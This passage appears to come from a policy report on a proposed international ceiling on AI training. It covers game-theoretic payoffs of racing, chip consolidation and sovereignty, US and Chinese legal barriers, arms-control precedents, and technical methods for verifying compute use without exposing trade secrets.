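| Winning is worth 1,000 | 55% |

The leader's choice depends most on the values assigned to winning and to catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe means extinction may find −500 far too mild, and at −5,000 a risk of less than 1% is enough for the leader to accept the ceiling. If someone expects the winner to dominate the world for generations, they may value victory at 1,000, in which case the leader keeps racing unless catastrophe is more likely than not.

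The example also assumes that the ceiling eliminates the leader's advantage. Under the MIRI agreement, companies could keep using the large models they had already trained, so the leader might retain some of that advantage. If its position under the ceiling were worth 60 instead of 50, it would accept the ceiling at a risk of 3.5%.

Cheating can be added too. Let *c* be the probability that the laggard secretly breaks the ceiling. In that case, assume that the leader loses the race, has still paid for monitoring, and faces the original risk of catastrophe from the laggard's work. The leader's payoff from the treaty falls to 40 − 50*c* − 500*cq*, and it accepts only if:

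*q* > (30 + 50*c*) / (570 − 500*c*)

With a 20% chance of cheating, the threshold rises from 5.3% to 8.5%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, as Scher and colleagues assume, the leader should sign as long as the chance of successful cheating is below 27%. Dodge and Hochberg think China would almost certainly cheat. If cheating were certain, the leader should not sign at any level of risk, because it would lose the race without preventing a catastrophe. Two leaders who agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about the treaty because only one of them trusts the inspectors.

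### How much is winning worth?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to question these numbers. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published the volume with a University of Pennsylvania research center. Most contributors use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. None of the contributors proposes a ceiling like MIRI's.

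The political scientist James Fearon thinks that getting AGI first would bring much less military power than people expect. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AGI would remove that protection only if it enabled a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance, and a rival could respond with decoys or by smuggling weapons into the attacker's country.

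If Fearon is right, the gap between winning and losing is smaller than in the example. With winning worth 70 and losing worth 30, the leader would accept a ceiling at a risk of 3.2%. But he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, the danger that most concerns MIRI. He is more worried about terrorists using AI to develop biological weapons. The United States and China could share an interest in preventing that, as they do in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, without wanting to limit themselves.

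Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect any lead to be short and uncertain, which also makes winning less valuable. Yet they believe arms control for AI cannot work. They argue that civilian and military AI are so similar and so closely connected that a state could not prove its compliance without exposing economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to keep military AI systems recognizably different from civilian ones. A state could therefore doubt that winning would bring it much and still reject inspections because they would expose too much.

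Karl Mueller, who writes about deterrence, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual effects. A president who believes the winner will dominate the world will act as though victory is worth 1,000, even if Fearon is right. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. He admits that governments influence these beliefs less than companies do, and that companies have reasons to make large claims to investors.

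Mueller also suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage and then put them to better use. A ceiling would stop the research that China hoped to exploit. If following closely behind were worth more than 40 points to Beijing, it too would refuse a ceiling when it saw no risk of catastrophe. The assumption that China would welcome limits because it is behind is therefore less safe than Dodge and Hochberg suggest.

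Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have advanced. She prefers fast progress that others can observe, and a long halt could extend the uncertainty she fears. But she recognizes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by hiding its work even though both would do better if neither did. She suggests that states start with small steps that do not require intrusive inspections, such as tracking computing power and energy use.

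Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, comes closest to MIRI's view of the incentives. He argues that competition encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Countries share an interest in escaping this competition, but he describes that interest as poorly perceived. They would act on it only if the danger were large enough and the downsides of escape manageable. Brundage wants safety and security standards that each side can verify. A leading state would find these easier to accept than a ceiling because it could keep building more powerful models.

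### Declaring training runs without limiting them

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a weaker bargain. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation, and could then go ahead with it. Only failing to declare such a run would be illegal. National laws would require companies and data center operators to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for limited access to a site if it found discrepancies.

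The purpose is to warn each side of what the other is doing. Daley thinks this would appeal to both if they expected to keep developing AI, doubted that a small lead would become permanent, and feared the consequences of an emergency response to a surprise more than they valued secrecy. The warning would have to come early, because if the technical body discovered an illegal run only after the rival had finished training and copied the model, it would be too late to prevent anything.

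Cheating would also do less harm under Daley's bargain than under a ceiling, because the leader would still be working at full speed when its rival cheated, instead of having stopped its own training. It would have lost only some secrecy and the cost of monitoring. This greatly weakens Dodge and Hochberg's main objection. The bargain would not satisfy the R Street Institute, which wants American negotiators to avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs" because it fears they would lead to limits on American companies.

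MIRI would instead object that two governments could declare every run and still build the superintelligence it fears. The leader would give up less than under a ceiling, but it would also be less protected. Warning might give the governments a chance to object or negotiate, but it would not remove the risk of catastrophe, whereas the ceiling in the example does.

The leader might refuse to give up even this much. Daley accepts that if a large enough lead brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would lose by giving its rival time to respond. Suppose, to extend the illustration, that the warning reduces the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6. Leaving catastrophe aside, its expected payoff falls by 10 points if winning is worth 100, but by 100 points if winning brings a lasting monopoly worth 1,000. Daley assumes, without claiming to have shown, that the two governments'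 interests overlap enough for a deal. Fearon's doubts about the military value of AGI suggest that they might, but a government that speaks of global dominance in AI may believe that winning would bring a lasting monopoly.

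## Does gathering AI chips into monitored sites ask too much of national sovereignty?

A government could decide that it has nothing to gain from an AI race and still refuse to give its rival a list of its data centers. Chip consolidation requires such a list, and it also gives foreign officials a say over which chips may be moved and which must be powered down.

### How consolidation would work

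In an appendix to the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues describe how each state would find its own chips while other members check that it has not missed or hidden any. Before the agreement takes effect, governments would begin tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and prepare secure space for chips that would have to move.

On the first day, every owner of a cluster above the 16-chip limit must report it to the national authorities. Officials and foreign inspectors go straight to the sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to prevent chip smuggling. These sites can usually keep running where they are, with monitoring added.

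The authorities then look for smaller clusters. They collect several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server builders such as Dell and Lenovo, compare what each buyer received with what it declared, and interview people who build and maintain data centers. By day 100 they should have found every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move to secured facilities, and foreign inspectors travel with the major shipments.

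Other governments use satellites and their intelligence services to check the result. Inspectors sample the sales records and visit sites that use unusual amounts of power, including aluminum smelters, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data center.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring starts by | Time to train to 10^24 FLOP | Power for the chips alone | MIRI's view of finding it |
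|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 7 megawatts | Probably traceable |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 70 kilowatts | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Likely to be challenging |

The training times assume, as MIRI does, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. They closely match the deadlines, so the authorities should reach most clusters at about the time their owners could exceed the ceiling.

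The power figures, which assume 700 watts per chip, help explain why small clusters are much harder to find. A site that draws 70 megawatts needs substations and transmission lines that satellites can see. Sixteen chips draw about as much power as a home electric car charger, so inspectors have to rely on sales records and informants to find them.

The draft's deadlines conflict. Its main text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A state that kept to the appendix's schedule would be in breach of the treaty after four months.

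Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declaration, although they grant it would be politically easier. Some owners would refuse to take part, and Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. A small hidden share could also be dangerous. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the higher figure is right and 1% of those chips ended up in one secret facility, that facility could reach the ceiling in little more than a day.

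Smuggling also makes it awkward for China to declare its chips honestly. American investigators could compare the serial numbers in the register with Nvidia's sales records to work out who had broken the export controls. Beijing would probably want an amnesty before it handed over the register.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also prefers tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because a cheating state could spread its training across many small sites. But it warns that getting the access this requires may be politically difficult.

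### What the draft says about sovereignty

Complaints about sovereignty can mean several things, and the draft answers some of them much better than others.

A state may object to foreign authority over strategic infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and ministries depend on data centers, and the agreement's technical body could order a country to gather its AI chips into fewer of them. It could also limit how fast the chips run and how much data passes between them, to help inspectors tell permitted work from banned training. Private ownership of the data centers would not answer this objection, because the technical body would still have authority over how they are run.

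Foreign intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are, so the register of locations would probably reveal little new about them. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms under START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty. But Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable", and a military planner could reasonably see the register as a list of targets.

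The draft does more for private owners, who keep legal title to their chips. Governments may also offer them compensation or subsidized electricity. But owners lose much of the control that normally comes with property, and a university with 64 H100s would have to send them to someone else's facility. Letting private owners keep chips at their own sites is therefore mainly a concession to large cloud companies.

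Control of the council matters less to the United States and China, because each has a veto under the MIRI agreement. Other countries with AI industries, such as France, have more reason to complain, because the council may invite them to join its debates but need not give them a vote. The If Anyone Builds It draft spreads power more widely, through a conference that sets overall policy and gives the United States one vote, the same as every other member.

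A state might also fear depending on chips that others could switch off or seize. The council can order a violator to give up its hardware, and it may be able to disable chips remotely. The United States and China could each veto such a decision against itself.

The veto does not protect against the draft's last resort, which allows any member with credible evidence of a serious violation to seize or destroy another's chips without asking the council first. The council reviews the action afterward, but the United States and China could each veto a finding that its own action was unjustified. For these two countries, this is the most serious sovereignty objection, and private ownership does not address it.

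Chinese officials already worry about remote control of chips. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A treaty could forbid anyone to use an off switch without China's consent, but this would reassure Beijing only if it believed the chips could not be shut off without that consent. Washington would have similar doubts about a switch that Chinese engineers helped to design.

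### What American law would require

The closest American precedent for foreign inspection of private industry is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. In 1996 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended approval with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. The full Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997 and attached 28 conditions, according to Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*.

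Similar conditions would cause serious problems for the MIRI agreement. The U.S. Senate (1997) insisted that any amendment to the convention come back to it for approval as a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees, so American and Chinese representatives could change the terms without the Senate's approval.

The Senate also restricted the intelligence the United States could give to the convention's inspectors. Officials first had to remove anything that might reveal its sources and determine that a leak would do minimal damage. The MIRI draft's requirement to share everything with both governments would conflict with these restrictions. If the United States told the technical body about a hidden data center in China, the Chinese government would receive the tip too.

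Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted* summarizes other conditions, which put the Constitution above the convention and limited the annual American contribution to $25 million. Under the MIRI draft, the council's members fund its regular budget, so the United States and China alone would at first pay for a worldwide inspectorate.

Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued that its inspections violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms obtained a requirement for search warrants, but the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* maintained that the treaty still undermined constitutional rights. Clinton certified that the government would get a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that an owner refused.

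Congress put the warrant rules into law in 1998. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, an owner may turn inspectors away "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs an administrative warrant for a routine visit. A judge must issue it promptly if officials show that the convention covers the site and that the inspectorate chose the site properly. A challenge inspection requires probable cause, meaning evidence that gives good reason to believe someone has broken the law.

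The law also bars inspectors from seeing research, pricing and personnel data unless the convention requires access, and it forbids sending samples to foreign laboratories. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. He or she may also reject an individual inspector, and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing that rejection.

A chip treaty could accommodate search warrants, though not easily. MIRI's proposed challenge inspections must begin within 24 hours, and a US judge might decide that a Chinese accusation did not establish probable cause. The United States would then breach the treaty because its courts had followed the Constitution. Nobody knows how often this would happen, since no state requested a challenge inspection during the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

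The president's power to refuse inspections would do more damage. If American law included this power, Beijing would want it too, and each government could keep inspectors out of the data centers that most worried the other.

Permanent inspectors also raise a question of property rights. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organizers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it also said that governments may generally require owners to accept reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit. Congress could therefore license large data centers and make inspection a condition of the license. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each, though these work for an American regulator.

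For chips that have to move, Scher and colleagues suggest using eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. At 2025 prices, buying a cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost roughly $31 million. That price is unlikely to stop a government that wants the treaty, although owners could sue for more.

A lower chip limit might not bind Americans automatically. The Montreal Protocol restricts ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat its members' later decisions as enforceable American law, out of concern about handing lawmaking power to an international body. Congress could authorize an American agency to adopt new chip limits under the treaty MIRI proposes, but the agency would probably need time to write the rules, and MIRI wants emergency changes to take effect immediately.

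### What Chinese law would require

China would have to change or make exceptions to several laws. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It also requires special protection for "important data", which would probably include a national register of AI chips. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, restricts what officials can share with foreigners.

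Without new legal protection, a Chinese data center manager who explained a network diagram to an American inspector could also face prosecution. China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security even if they are unclassified. Under the Export Control Law, a Chinese company may need a license to give controlled technology to a foreigner, even within China.

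Beijing could remove these obstacles more easily than Washington could remove its own. The Standing Committee of the national legislature can both ratify a treaty that conflicts with existing law and amend that law. A Chinese company would have little chance of blocking inspections in court if the Communist Party's leaders had approved them. The laws are therefore better evidence of what those leaders want to protect than of what they could legally concede.

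China has accepted foreign inspections before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has hosted hundreds of inspections. For years, Beijing also refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing secrecy and sovereignty. After Congress threatened in 2020 to force those companies off American exchanges, the two governments reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors examined the audit files in Hong Kong that autumn, and China relaxed its confidentiality rules the following year.

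The audit dispute shows that Beijing can change its position when refusal becomes damaging. But it had less at stake there than it would in AI, and the auditors could make their files available in Hong Kong. Inspectors would have to visit the mainland to check a 100,000-chip data center there, because it is too large to move for an inspection.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed much stronger international control over nuclear technology than monitored sites would impose on AI chips. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only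 after the system of control was working.

Days later, the Soviet Union proposed reversing the order, so that states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before settling the details of inspection. Soviet officials objected that an authority the United States and its friends could dominate would let foreigners interfere in the Soviet economy. They also did not want to give up the veto or let the United States keep its bombs in the meantime. That December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council.

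Sovereignty may not have been Moscow's main reason for refusing. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. A government determined to have the weapon would probably have rejected a gentler plan too, so the episode is limited evidence about inspections.

The MIRI agreement avoids some of the Baruch Plan's most provocative demands. Private owners keep their chips, and both great powers have a veto and register chips on the same schedule. China also has strong AI companies, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. The If Anyone Builds It draft is closer to what the Soviet Union rejected, because a majority could overrule a great power.

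But China could still complain that the MIRI agreement would lock it into second place. China trails in advanced chipmaking, and the draft bans research into better AI chips. Members would need the council's consensus to move chipmaking equipment from one country to another, so the United States could keep the best machines out of China indefinitely. In return, members could normally buy finished AI chips from one another. That would undo much of the present American export ban and let China get more computing power, but China would still depend on foreign suppliers.

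Controlling AI chips now would be more disruptive than controlling nuclear technology would have been in 1946. No country had a nuclear power industry then, whereas companies and governments use AI chips every day. But controls on AI chips might also be easier to enforce. Belfield notes that each of the civilian goods on the main list of nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

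### States that accept nuclear inspectors

Many countries later accepted a less demanding system of nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors check that civilian material does not go into weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, and may also look for undeclared material in 144 states. In the European Union, the European Atomic Energy Community legally owns civilian enriched uranium and plutonium, although operators have the right to use them. Sovereignty has therefore not prevented states from admitting inspectors or, in the EU, from giving up formal ownership.

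Argentina and Brazil are an encouraging example because they were rivals. Both had secretive nuclear programs, yet in 1991 they set up a joint agency through which inspectors from each country visit the other's facilities. But neither had a bomb, and both had returned to civilian government. They gave up the option of building a weapon, whereas the United States and China would have to stop work that their companies already do.

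The United States and China have accepted much less nuclear inspection than most countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require safeguards on recognized nuclear powers, so each volunteers a list of civilian facilities that the IAEA may choose to inspect, and each can remove a site from its list. Both governments would find it much easier to agree to a chip register on those terms. MIRI could not accept it, because either government could leave out a data center of 10,000 chips, which is enough to reach the ceiling in little more than a day.

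## Can inspectors enter data centers without learning secrets?

Even a government that agreed to list all its large data centers might refuse to let foreign officials inside them. The buildings hold trade secrets worth billions of dollars, and some are also used for military and intelligence work. An inspector who can tell whether a company is training a banned model will probably also learn commercial or government secrets.

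### Why monitoring can threaten the state that accepts it

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. An arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but that monitoring can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in an arms race or a war, as Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. When no level of monitoring is both informative enough and safe enough, the states keep arming, even if both would prefer to stop. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is so rare.

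Some leaks are unavoidable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) gives the example of a state that must reveal where its military bases are to prove they hold no banned weapons, which gives its rival a list of targets. Other leaks are side effects, as when an inspector who came to count missiles notices how the base is guarded. Inspectors may also gather intelligence deliberately. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, according to Vaynman, and both governments quietly accepted it. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military.

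A treaty that relies on satellite photographs exposes nothing new, because a state can already photograph its rival's territory without permission. Inspectors, cameras and meters inside a building need the host's consent.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how severe the tradeoff is. If permitted and banned uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is deeply embedded in civilian industry, a close look also exposes more information unrelated to the treaty. Both are true of AI, which is why Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control.

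Their verdict is mainly about telling military AI from civilian AI. To enforce a development ceiling, inspectors would instead need to tell whether a large training run is under way. Training a frontier model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while chips that answer customers' requests can work in much smaller groups. Newer training methods blur this difference because a model may generate huge numbers of trial answers while it learns, which looks much like serving customers. But large-scale training is still easier to recognize than a military purpose.

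A ceiling does nothing about the second feature, since civilian and military customers can still share a data center.

### What would an inspector learn?

Daley says a monitor might ask about chip counts, connections, activity and network traffic, among other things. The MIRI agreement adds a developer's code, data and unfinished models. Each of these would help establish compliance but would also reveal other information.

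| What the inspector checks | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | How much computing power the country can mobilize |
| How the chips are connected | Bottlenecks, and what to sabotage in a war |
| Power use and chip activity over time | How often the company starts new experiments, and how reliable its equipment is |
| Network traffic | How busy its customers are, and perhaps who they are |
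| Training code and data | The methods that make its models better than a competitor's |
| Copies of an unfinished model | The weights, which are the numerical settings that make up the model |

Losing the weights would do the most damage, because a thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the MIRI agreement's ban on storage devices is a sensible precaution.

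Inspectors could protect the code and the weights by measuring the building from outside, but they would learn less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how well electricity readings would reveal secret computation if the operator tried to disguise it. They took measurements on Nvidia A100s, which are older AI chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the facility's declared capacity. An operator who matched the energy use of the declared work could hide at least 41%.

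The figure fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case, where the verifier had extra powers such as rerunning the declared work. To rerun it, the verifier needs either the code and data or a machine that both sides trust to hold them. If the result carried over to a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5.9% of its capacity could still reach MIRI's ceiling in about two days.

Daley accepts that better analysis of seemingly harmless data would catch more cheating, but argues that it would also make spying easier. Regular reports of chip use could show how quickly a laboratory runs its experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, they might reveal when its next model is due. A government also has to worry about what a rival with better AI could extract from the same records in ten years.

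Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads the host to hand over less, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the host's fear grows. In 2021, Vaynman assessed small satellites, drones, 3D printing and AI as tools for monitoring treaties, and AI was the only one she expected to make agreements less likely overall. She reasoned that an inspected state could not know what its rival's algorithms could infer, and that the rival would not want to explain them.

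Vaynman's remedy is "demonstrable control" over what monitors collect. A mounted camera gives the host more of this control than a human inspector does, because the host can check where the camera points and how sharp its pictures are. The host cannot check what an inspector remembers, even after confiscating her notes. Daley extends this idea to a whole treaty and calls the requirement filterability. Monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. He regards the idea that anyone could achieve this for AI data centers against a hostile state as conjecture.

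Businesses have begun to ask for something similar. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes letting people who entrust sensitive data to an AI service inspect each disclosure the service makes to others. A customer who dislikes what she finds can switch to another service, but a state would have to accuse its treaty partner of spying.

### What earlier inspectors were allowed to see

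In December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy about a ban on all nuclear tests. He offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, to investigate tremors that might be underground explosions. He also offered to host three automatic seismic stations, with precautions to stop visiting foreign staff from spying. The United States had wanted at least eight inspections and came down to seven.

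Daley describes both numbers, which did not come from seismologists, as political judgments about how much doubt each government could tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. The Soviet Union kept its territory closed to inspectors, and both countries then carried out hundreds of underground tests.

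A similar compromise on AI might limit construction of giant new data centers, which satellites can see, without restricting training in existing ones. Such a deal would be easier to sign, but it would not stop anyone from building the systems MIRI fears.

The Soviet Union had objected to foreign monitors, but in 1988 it let American scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Daley also notes that an international group of experts spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants AI laboratories, chipmakers and governments to start similar tests well before any treaty, and to work much faster.

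On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention its first inspectorate. Negotiators in Geneva had worked on it for more than six years. It would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said further changes would not make the draft acceptable. He argued that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to catch cheats.

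The two complaints were hard to satisfy together, because a visit limited enough to protect a drug company's secrets might miss a weapons program, while a more thorough one would expose more of the company's work. Critics of AI inspections could object to almost any design on the same grounds.

Secrecy was only one reason for the refusal. The Bush administration was skeptical of several arms control treaties, and Daley also mentions disputes over export controls. But the United States did have biodefense secrets to protect. That September, the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The convention still has no inspectorate.

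Inspectors have kept their access under the Chemical Weapons Convention through managed access, in which they negotiate with the host over what they may see in sensitive places. The convention's rules for challenge inspections let the host remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present, and insist that inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means.

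These methods protect manufacturing processes and unrelated military work. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to commercial chemical plants, so foreign inspection is compatible with a profitable industry. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no challenge inspection has ever taken place, so managed access has never been tested on a government that other members had formally accused of cheating.

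The timetable would also need to change. Under the convention, a host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. Traces of a nerve agent may well last that long, but a data center's operator could use the time to delete logs and send a finished model elsewhere. This is a good reason for the MIRI draft's limit of 24 hours.

The closest parallel is in the nuclear industry. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need to know how they are being used. But the design of a centrifuge is a valuable trade secret, and anyone who learns it could help another country build a bomb. In the early 1980s the countries with this technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA. Inspectors can ask to enter the centrifuge hall without warning, and the operator has two hours to let them in. Once inside,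 the inspectors follow agreed routes and look for signs that someone has rearranged the pipes to make bomb material.

The European company Urenco has run its plants under such rules for decades. China has accepted IAEA inspectors at a Russian-supplied centrifuge plant in Shaanxi. This suggests that Beijing does not object in principle to letting foreigners into a sensitive industrial building, although it volunteered that plant.

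In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Officials said they were protecting a Brazilian invention, while some critics suspected they were hiding where the technology came from. Under a settlement that autumn, the centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors could see the pipes and valves around them and measure the uranium going in and out. That gave inspectors enough access to do their job, and the plant opened in 2006.

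The Resende settlement worked because uranium does not disappear during processing. If the amounts entering and leaving match, and the product is fuel for power stations, inspectors can infer a great deal about machines they have never seen. They can't verify computation by comparing what enters and leaves a data center, because it could receive ordinary requests and send back ordinary answers while some of its chips trained a banned model, and the finished model could stay in the building.

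### Could AI inspectors see less and still know enough?

Managed access could help in a data center if inspectors chose at random which racks to check, as Belfield suggests. Suppose an operator has tampered with 5% of the racks, and inspectors can recognize tampering when they see it. If they check 60 random racks, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one bad rack, and the host can keep the rest of the building closed.

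The method is much weaker against a careful cheat. If only 0.5% of the racks are bad, an inspector who opens the same number as before has a 26% chance of finding one, and would need to open roughly 600 for a 95% chance. In a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 0.5% is 500 of them, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in a little over three weeks.

Like Resende, other proposals monitor what goes in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster. A fingerprint is a short code, computed from the data, that does not reveal what the data contains. If the operator later declares what the cluster was doing, inspectors can check the declaration against the fingerprints. The method provides raw evidence of how the chips were used, but other checks must establish whether that use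 was legal.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper published by MIRI, proposes adding a closed environment in which auditing software reruns recorded work and controls what leaves the room. Rerunning the work helps make up for the missing balance by checking whether the declared work accounts for what the chips did. The design relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other.

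Trust is also the main difficulty with any instrument that two rivals share, because the inspectors must be sure that its readings are accurate and the host must be sure that it reveals nothing else. This is easiest when the question is narrow. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Inspecting a data center involves harder questions and requires more complicated equipment.

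In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center. Both governments would inspect its hardware and software, then use it to run checks on confidential material, and only the results would come out. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data center computation unverifiable today but think five years of serious effort could make them verifiable.

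Software has one clear advantage over a human inspector because its owners can erase its memory. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, describes an experiment by Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The experiment showed how two parties could work together when each had data it did not want to reveal to the other. Such experiments depend on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that shields data from the machine's owner. But Anthropic and the British government were cooperating, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would work between rivals.

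*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside such a protected area. The auditor reads a company's code and answers questions from a verifier who never sees it. To stop the verifier from reconstructing the code one question at a time, the system limits the answers to about 80 bits per session, the equivalent of about 80 yes-or-no answers.

At that rate, copying the trillion-weight model described earlier would take about 100 billion sessions. But 80 well-chosen answers might be enough to learn whether a rival had adopted a new training method. The limit therefore protects weights far better than it protects ideas. One version of the system also sends some of the material to an outside AI company for analysis, which Beijing could hardly accept if the company were American.

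Daley cites another experiment that measured how much information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He treats it as a demonstration of a method. A treaty would involve many more tasks over many years, and a foreign intelligence agency could combine the answers with everything else it knew.

The most ambitious remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Glaser, Barak and Goldston devised one for nuclear warheads. The host secretly sets a group of detectors to the reverse of the neutron pattern that a genuine warhead produces. A genuine warhead then fills in what is missing, so every detector ends up with the same reading, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on which warhead, so the host cannot adjust them to suit a fake without risking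 detection. Seager, Stoddard and MacArthur reported that a panel at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the idea in 2014 and found it a useful model but difficult to put into practice.

In AI, a company would first publish fingerprints of its training data and starting weights to fix them in place. It could then prove that every step of the training used those inputs, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Earlier systems of this kind did not hide the model's architecture (its internal layout), which developers often keep secret. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) outline a design that would also hide the architecture. They expect it to add less than 10% to the cost of training and take about 36 months to develop.

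Such a proof would let a Chinese company show an American inspector that a training run had stayed below the ceiling without handing over its code. But it would cover only the run the company declared. It could not show that the chips in the next building were idle, so inspectors would still need to count chips and monitor sites.

### Trade secrets and espionage

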